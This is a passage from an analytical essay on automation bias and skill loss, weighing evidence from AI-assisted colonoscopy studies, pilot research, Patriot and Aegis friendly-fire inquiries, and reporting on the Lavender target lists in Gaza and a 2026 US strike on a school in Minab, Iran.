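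The aircraft's design made things worse. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated it as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The flight director reappeared several times with commands that may have encouraged him to keep pulling up. The BEA also thought surprise had badly disrupted the crew's response. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same type of aircraft and kept control. The accident supports the claim that unpractised crews can fail disastrously when automation disconnects without warning, but it is weak evidence that long use of automation had eroded this crew's skills, since missing training, confusing signals and shock could together explain most of what they did.

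### Polish doctors before and after AI

The most prominent medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked back at records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the equipment automatically turned the AI on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change to give doctors time to get used to the system.

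Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Later, on days when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed over the winter. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. They could not adjust well for why patients came in, because the reason was unknown for 37 per cent of them.

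The number of diagnostic colonoscopies also rose sharply, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The increase came mainly from a pause in Poland's national screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors find less, so haste could be a rival explanation, but with screening paused the doctors may have been no busier overall. They were probably seeing different patients, though, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking, which would have been the best check for haste.

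The results with AI suggest that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. In the second period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of AI-assisted examinations, which is also below their 28.4 per cent before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. If patients in both periods had been equally likely to have adenomas and the doctors had lost only some unaided skill, one would expect AI to make up for much of the loss. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 could be chance, and careless searching could lower detection both with and without AI.

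The drop also varied widely between clinics and between doctors. At one clinic the rate fell from 39.7 per cent to about 28, while at another it barely moved, from 21.7 to about 21. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 per cent to 22.4, and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2 to 22.4. By these figures, the women's examinations accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that clinics with unusually high rates may just have drifted back towards the average.

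Even if AI caused the whole drop, "deskilling" might be the wrong word. The doctors were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI, and only about three months had passed. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in that time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which is closer to a bad habit than a lost ability. According to the Czech news article *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* on Centrum.cz, Romańczyk has said that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or carried out the examination differently.

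The harm to patients is uncertain too. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight, compared with six), so the decline seems to have been in less advanced growths. Some of those would have become dangerous, but most adenomas never do.

### The published replies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on the rest. A doctor might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on getting a full view of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only when nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong.

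This is close to Kahn's argument about the bombsight, and it could be true of colonoscopy. But the letter's claim that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening is too strong, because the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. If they had been getting a fuller view of the bowel wall, one might have expected them to find more adenomas.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov discuss sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas and that the Polish study left out of its detection rate. They argue that AI helps less with these lesions, and that doctors who wait for the software's markings may stop searching systematically for what it misses. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any loss of skill could be larger for such lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. The detection rate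 is therefore a rather lenient test, because it leaves out growths that the software is bad at finding, for which doctors most need unaided skill.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori also call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say the field needs trials to find out whether the effect is real. Some of the coverage makes much stronger claims. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* news article, says evidence suggests that deskilling has started in medicine and other fields. The longer studies make this doubtful, at least for colonoscopy.

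### Longer studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies for *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

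The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced.

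The absence of a significant loss does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also did not measurably improve their results while it was on. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little reason to lose skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did at most 25 examinations in the last phase. That group's trial also lasted about two years, long enough for ordinary learning to hide some loss of skill. The researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so they would have missed any decline in finding smaller ones.

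Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The effect might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) makes that explanation less convincing. It studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Much like the Polish doctors, the doctors there worked both with and without AI, but they did so for three years. Their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before AI kept improving at unaided detection, and those who had found few showed no significant change. The study covered 4,712 matched patients but only one hospital, and as in Norway,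 three years of ordinary learning could hide a modest loss of skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the groups probably differed in unmeasured ways. This is plausible but doesn't exclude distraction. If Henry and East are right, the problem would be inattention while the AI is on, and these doctors' unaided skill could be perfectly sound.

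None of this shows what happens to people who learn with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, found that no included trial had tested trainees afterwards without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and reported that those who had trained with it later performed better colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could have changed the result. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that newcomers who learn with an aid must end up worse.

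### What fades first, and whether it comes back

The flight studies agree fairly well on the order in which skills fade. Pilots keep well-practised handling of the controls longest, although they become less precise. They have more trouble recalling seldom-used procedures, working out which instrument is wrong and keeping a mental picture of the situation. Casner, quoted in Inside Science, calls maintaining that picture "flat-out intellectual work". The colonoscopy studies concern a different skill, searching an image for something that may not be there, and they disagree on whether it fades at all.

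Nobody has a reliable figure for how fast skill is lost. The 1971 experiment found a clear loss of mental skills after four months, but its participants had stopped flying completely. The Polish drop, if AI caused it, appeared within about three months. In Japan there was no visible decline after three years.

Even less evidence exists on whether practice restores a faded skill. Haslbeck and Hörmann's results suggest that recent practice helps, and they recommend training or more short-haul flying for long-haul crews, but they did not retrain and retest the rusty pilots. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, notes that pilots with a lot of hand-flying in light aircraft often have stronger manual skills when they move to automated cockpits, though these pilots may also have liked hand-flying most to begin with. Casner's pilots got no visible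 benefit from airline training in handling puzzling instrument readings, so practice may need to cover faults that people don't expect.

### From the cockpit to the target folder

An analyst's work is mostly the kind of thinking that Casner's pilots found hard. She has to remember what she knows about a site, notice when two sources disagree and decide which one to doubt. If those abilities fade first in analysts too, their continued fluency with the software could mislead an armed force about their skill. An analyst might also notice that a label looks odd, as nearly all the pilots noticed the faults they faced, but then fail to open another image. An observer would probably call this automation bias, but telling her to be more sceptical would not help much if she no longer knew what to check.

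Haslbeck and Hörmann's finding about recent practice probably applies to analysts too. A senior analyst who last assessed a site without software two years ago may be a worse reviewer than others would expect from her rank, and like Gillen's pilots, she may not realise it.

If military analysts lose skill, they are unlikely to lose it at the same speed as pilots and doctors. The Polish and Japanese doctors still worked without AI on a large share of their cases, and pilots still make some landings by hand. An analyst who uses Maven on every shift might never practice without it, so her skills could fade faster than theirs. But she can often study a still image for as long as her workload allows, while a pilot near a stall has seconds and a doctor has to search a moving picture.

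A pilot needs to navigate without the computer mainly when it fails, which is rare, whereas an analyst who reviews recommendations needs her own judgement for every one of them, even when the software is working normally. A modest loss of skill could therefore let errors through week after week without causing a failure dramatic enough to expose the problem.

Practice is also harder to arrange for analysts. They seldom learn whether they were right, so an analyst could spend many hours working by hand and only become more confident in her mistakes. And if the enemy has built a new kind of decoy, analysts who still know everything they knew three years ago might miss it.

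Armed forces also usually move people to new posts every few years, so many analysts may leave before their skills fade, and their replacements may have only ever worked with the software. The studies of veteran pilots and doctors offer little evidence about these replacements. Orzeszko's comparison of trainees is closer to their situation. An army could run a similar comparison on a larger scale by training some analysts without the software for their first six months, then having everyone assess the same old target folders by hand.

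## Air defence crews and the shooting down of friendly and civilian aircraft

Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons since the 1980s, much longer than any targeting cell has used AI. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and help crews identify them, and in some modes they can fire without waiting for human approval. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators go through the recordings and question the people involved, so outsiders know more about these mistakes than about those made by targeting cells. But nobody holds an inquiry when a crew spots a false alarm and doesn't fire, so the accidents can show how human review fails but not how often it does.

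### The British Tornado

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in that mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, says he urged caution in 1992, without success.

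Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

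The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. Neither source gives a starting point, so the two figures may cover different periods. The difference matters because a minute might be long enough to ask another unit what it can see.

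The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming down to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to use a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

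The IFF check failed for several reasons. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for the simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The board also counted the missing codes as a factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered either query.

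The crew checked the label on the screen and the result seemed to confirm it, but they were wrong to treat the lack of a reply as strong evidence. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), past exercises and tests had shown electronic identification to be unreliable, partly because too many queries could overload a transponder. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt the label. The crew showed automation bias, but the Army had taught them to trust the system.

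### Rare errors among thousands of friendly flights

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile alerts would have been wrong. A system can therefore identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be much less reliable when it reports a missile. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units actually hit friendly aircraft.

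The panel judged the defence against missiles a substantial success, since none of the nine caused damage or deaths. It thought the largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also blamed the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises and never been fixed, and the poor links between units, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

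### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, according to Hawley, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready again.

On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The director either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure.

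Accounts differ on whether the crews misidentified the jet or responded to a false radar track. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's 2007 report also describes the jet as misclassified, but in *Patriot Wars* he writes that electromagnetic interference with the radar created a false missile track. In that account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

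If the later account is right, skill at recognising aircraft would not have helped, because the track on the screen was not an aircraft. The crews needed to know how their own radar could produce a false track, and what "ready" meant in automatic mode. Agreement between the two batteries may also have been weak evidence, since the same interference could have misled both.

An Army board found that the director had enough evidence to abort after the launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley attributes the board's judgement to hindsight bias. The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence.

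### Drills and judgement

In 2004 the general commanding the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the older experiments that Bainbridge cited, people could stay vigilant for only about half an hour, which suggests that no crew can do this. Hawley largely agrees, and says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. But he also thinks the Army made the problem much worse than it had to be.

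Hawley's main complaint is about training. He quotes the Army's own board of inquiry, which said that crews had practised "rote drills" at the expense of high-level judgement, and that Patriot was too lethal for people trained to such a limited standard. Crews learned to fight air battles much as they learned to set up the equipment, by repeating a fixed sequence. Units then tested them on that sequence, so a crew could pass every evaluation and believe itself ready without ever facing a confusing case. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training did not include this information.

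The Army later upgraded the software and tried out a larger command post, where more people would share the decision to fire. Hawley's team watched a unit train for the test of these changes in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, and crews still shot at friendly aircraft too often in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the upgraded system. The test suggests that better software and more people are not enough if training stays the same, although it had no comparison group of well-trained crews.

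By 2017 trainees were learning to question the system's classifications, which Hawley considers real progress. But courses were not much longer, crews still moved on before they became fully proficient, and crews still made similar errors in tests when events did not follow the script.

Hawley's account has some limits as evidence. He had predicted this kind of accident, so he had a reason to see it as confirmation, and some of the documents he quotes are classified. Still, the British board and the Defense Science Board both reported that crews had learned to trust the system, and the British board also criticised their training.

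### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian small boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with military and civilian traffic, and flew towards the ship. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the possible threat.

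In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives good support for the claim that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but not for the claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that the sensor data were accurate, but that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, which remained "a matter for human judgment". In his view, the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14 fighter.

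A crew member announced that the aircraft was an F-14 after he saw a transponder reply in a military mode that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that signal. Crowe thought the reply might have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed his query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the query window did not follow the target unless moved by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre disputed the F-14 label.

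The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain received correct figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. One of the crew then reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, when it was climbing. Three others shared his belief, though it was unclear whether each had reached it independently. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large display, which suggests that the crew had to work out the direction from changing numbers during a gunfight.

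Crowe argued that neither mistake was likely to have changed the outcome, because the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact closing on the ship. He was not a neutral judge, since he had first told the public that the airliner was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Crowe's endorsement accepts that the airliner was climbing and inside the corridor, but any claim about whether a captain who heard "climbing" would have held fire is a guess.

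The crew seem to have misread the figures from Aegis. They expected an attack, and after someone had said "F-14", they may have read the figures as showing what an F-14 would do. The pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of an engine fire made a similar mistake. Kahn and colleagues present the case as a bias against automation, but it does not fit algorithm aversion well, because Aegis made no recommendation for the crew to reject and nothing in Crowe's account suggests that they distrusted its figures.

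### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures or guard against it. The two systems have comparable functions, ranging from manual identification to firing without human action, but the services used them differently, as the table shows. The description of the Patriot crew comes from Hawley.

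| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Crews can switch on automatic identification functions separately or together |
| Who identifies a track | Mostly the software, supervised by two people in a van | Several qualified officers and sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Drills, speed and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may fail |
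| Authority in practice | Operators tended to cede it to the software | Doctrine favours the crew's decision |

The comparison shows that services can work differently with similar technology. It can't show which way is safer, because nobody has published how many tracks each service's crews handled or how many false ones they caught. The missions also differed, since Patriot crews were mainly waiting for ballistic missiles, which leave much less time to respond than an airliner does.

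The Navy evidence is also less reassuring than it looks. A 1991 training manual, written after the Vincennes shooting, warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also says that if time is short and crews can't get the correct reply, they must assume the contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew drew much the same conclusion about the Tornado.

A more recent case also complicates the contrast. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the jet was misidentified as an anti-ship cruise missile, and that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*,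 the Navy blamed too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across it and a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake). Even a service that prefers human decisions needs people who will challenge each other. The published summary does not mention automation, so this may not be a case of over-reliance.

### Whether any armed force has measured the loss of skill

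The Army briefing that Government Executive described comes closest to an official finding of skill loss. It said that for 12 years the Army had trained Patriot control officers to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air "have atrophied".

The briefing gives no measurements to support this. It also attributes the loss to a change in what crews trained for, which could have had the same effect on the crew of a fully manual system. And if the Army moved people between jobs as often as Hawley describes, few of the officers at the consoles in 2003 could have held the same job in 1991. Many had probably never learned the older skills, so the Army's loss of those skills, though serious, wasn't deskilling in the strict sense of individuals losing skills they once had.

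Hawley also argues that operators may lose proficiency as automation gives them less hands-on work, but his evidence for this comes from airline pilots. His evidence on Patriot crews is about poor preparation, which could look the same as faded skill in a single test. The Army could have collected better data during two decades of human-factors assessments, but Hawley found that these focused heavily on controls, displays and questionnaires. He points out that operators who don't know a new system well can't say what they are missing.

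None of the inquiries and studies cited here tested the same crews' unaided skill before and after automation. An armed force may have run such a test, with results that are classified or little known. Until one comes to light, the claim that automation has eroded military operators' skill is an inference from other professions. These accidents make it plausible but do not confirm it.

### The three views against the record

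The Tornado shooting fits the view that operators rubber-stamp recommendations better than the experiments with soldiers do. The crew had learned to trust a system that was usually right, and they accepted a wrong label when a mistake would obviously kill someone. This counts against the idea that high stakes make trained people wary of machines, although the crew also thought a missile was about to hit them, so not firing seemed dangerous too. The F/A-18 shooting fits less well, because the director, though formally in charge, never meant to approve a shot and gave an order that had an effect he didn't intend.

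Those who think operators are generally wary of automation can reply that Patriot also engaged nine real missiles, and that a slower, more suspicious crew might have let one through. The Vincennes case also supports their view, because the crew performed worse than their instruments. The inquiries would also have missed any other Patriot crews that rejected false tracks that month. The accidents are therefore weak evidence about operators in general, but this does not show that most operators were wary.

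The organisational view has the most support. People above the crews chose the broad criteria, sent a battery into position without its communications equipment, set the training standard and left the IFF problem unsolved for years. But inquiries tend to find such factors, and they rarely show which one, if corrected, would have saved the aircraft. Dozens of other batteries took part in the same campaign without shooting down a friendly aircraft, so chance and the particular crew must also have mattered. The Vincennes case is also evidence against simply adding reviewers, because several people in a well-staffed combat centre came to believe the same false report.

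In air defence, unlike most targeting, an apparent threat limits how long a crew has to decide. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute because they believed a missile was on its way. For a fixed target such as a warehouse, the Army would usually impose the limit, for instance by asking for the thousand decisions an hour that some of its leaders want.

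## Target lists in Gaza and Iran

The best-known figure for how long people spend reviewing a software recommendation in a real war is 20 seconds. It comes from *Lavender*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that one system, Gospel, recommended buildings to attack, and another, Lavender, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

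Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that it belonged to a man, because the armed wings did not include women. The army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Checking a person's sex would reveal the mistake if Lavender had flagged a woman using a militant's old phone, but not if it had flagged a male civil defence worker whose communications resembled a militant's, or a man who shared a militant's name. The officers said that Lavender made both kinds of mistake.

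If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or a month for 26 analysts working eight hours a day. Good analysts were presumably needed elsewhere, but a large army could easily have done the longer check.

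The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the conditions in international law and in its own directives. This contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender was for, and less directly their account of the 20 seconds, since requiring an independent examination doesn't show how long it lasted.

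No one has published logs that could settle the matter. The figure comes from a few people's memories of their own work, and it may not have been the average across the army.

### A short review under orders

Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of automation bias. The officers said their superiors had decided that 90 per cent accuracy was good enough and that officers needed to check only the person's sex. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was doing what the army had asked, whether or not he trusted Lavender. To find out whether he was biased, one would have to see how he decided when he had ten minutes, access to the intelligence and permission to reject the name.

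His commanders might have been biased themselves if they treated one sample from early in the war as a guarantee. But the officers describe people who knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong and went ahead, which is better described as accepting errors than overlooking them.

Later reporting put even more emphasis on commanders' decisions. For the New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (December 2024), Patrick Kingsley and colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They found that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars the limit had usually been far lower, and for many strikes officers had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had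 followed the law.

A limit like this matters however accurate the software is. Suppose officers attack 100 junior militants, all correctly identified. Under a limit of 20 civilian deaths per militant, the rules would allow up to 2,000 civilian deaths. The real number could be much lower, but a more sceptical reviewer would not change it, because the recommendations would contain no errors to correct.

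An order can also eventually produce a bias. An officer who has approved dozens of names a day for two months under instructions not to look further may keep approving them without looking further after the instructions change. Laboratory results make this plausible, but nobody has reported testing it on the officers who used Lavender.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, raises similar questions, but about a building rather than a list of people. The school was in session at the time. Amnesty International (2026) reports that US and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February 2026 and that, according to the provincial governor, the school was hit an hour later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes satellite imagery from about 15 minutes before the strike showing no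 damage to the site.

There is no final count of the dead. According to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran* (2026), the UN fact-finding mission on Iran uses the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 pupils. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), Drop Site News arrived at the same total, including 26 teachers. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

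Outlets disagree even about what Iranian state media said. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says they reported 168 dead, most of them children. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says they reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, 182 in all. Somebody may have mistaken a total for the number of children. The published figures range from just over 150 to 182.

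The building's history is clearer, because anyone can buy the satellite pictures. In 2013 it stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2016 it had a fence and its own entrance, and a picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. Military Times, citing Reuters, notes that the school also had a website.

The UN mission concluded that the missiles hit the school building they were aimed at, so the mistake was in choosing the target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to WBOI's broadcast, NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible, though the government has not publicly accepted this.

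Nearly everything known about what happened inside US Central Command (Centcom), which planned the strike, comes from anonymous sources. There are two main accounts. One is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. It is based on accounts from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The other is a CNN report from July, summarised in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Many other articles retell one or the other, so the number of headlines is a poor measure of how well the claims are supported.

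| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base years before the strike | Public satellite images |
| An analyst noticed the change, but the note never reached the main database | Unnamed sources, in both accounts |
| Commanders set aside warnings that target records were out of date | Three unnamed sources, CNN |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Unnamed inquiry officials, Bloomberg |
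| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed inquiry officials, Bloomberg |
| Maven was not at fault | Palantir, which makes it |

### How the school stayed on the list

The Pentagon's main targeting database, MIDB, still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB. People reviewed the building several times after that, but no one corrected the entry. Correcting it required someone to notice the error and then ask the office responsible for the entry to change it.

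Even before Maven, some target data in the mid-2010s campaign in Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, calls targeting a moribund career field that declined while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism. He says that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the work. If he is right, the armed forces lost much of their skill at vetting fixed targets before the software arrived. The cause would be a change of mission, as with the Patriot crews, and nobody seems to have measured the loss.

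According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which cites the New York Times, targeting staff used satellite pictures that were seven years old and did not show the school. But pictures that old would date from about 2019, when the fence had been up for about three years and the pitch for at least one. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed the fence and pitch and nobody recognised what these meant. In the second case, a reviewer could have caught the mistake without new intelligence.

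The UN mission gives another reason for the strike. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission reported that the US relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Bloomberg and CNN accounts do not mention a commander. Both reasons could be true, since a report of a commander would seem more believable at a place already listed as a base.

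CNN's sources say the Pentagon's systems did carry warnings that some Iranian target records were old and needed review, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the three sources gave "expediency" as the reason. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order was sensible in one way, because mobile targets change location, but it risked missing changes in how buildings at fixed sites were used.

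If this account is accurate, the commanders overrode the software's alert rather than deferring to it. More scepticism about software would not have helped, and might have made the alert easier to dismiss.

### Three dozen people and one label

Many people had a chance to question the label after it entered the process. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which reports later parts of the Bloomberg investigation, says about three dozen people were involved in the steps leading to the launch of the first Tomahawk missile. They included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Lawyers examined whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the likely harm to civilians. The responsible commander had to answer whether there was enough intelligence and whether the force had taken enough care to protect civilians, and for Minab the answer to both was yes.

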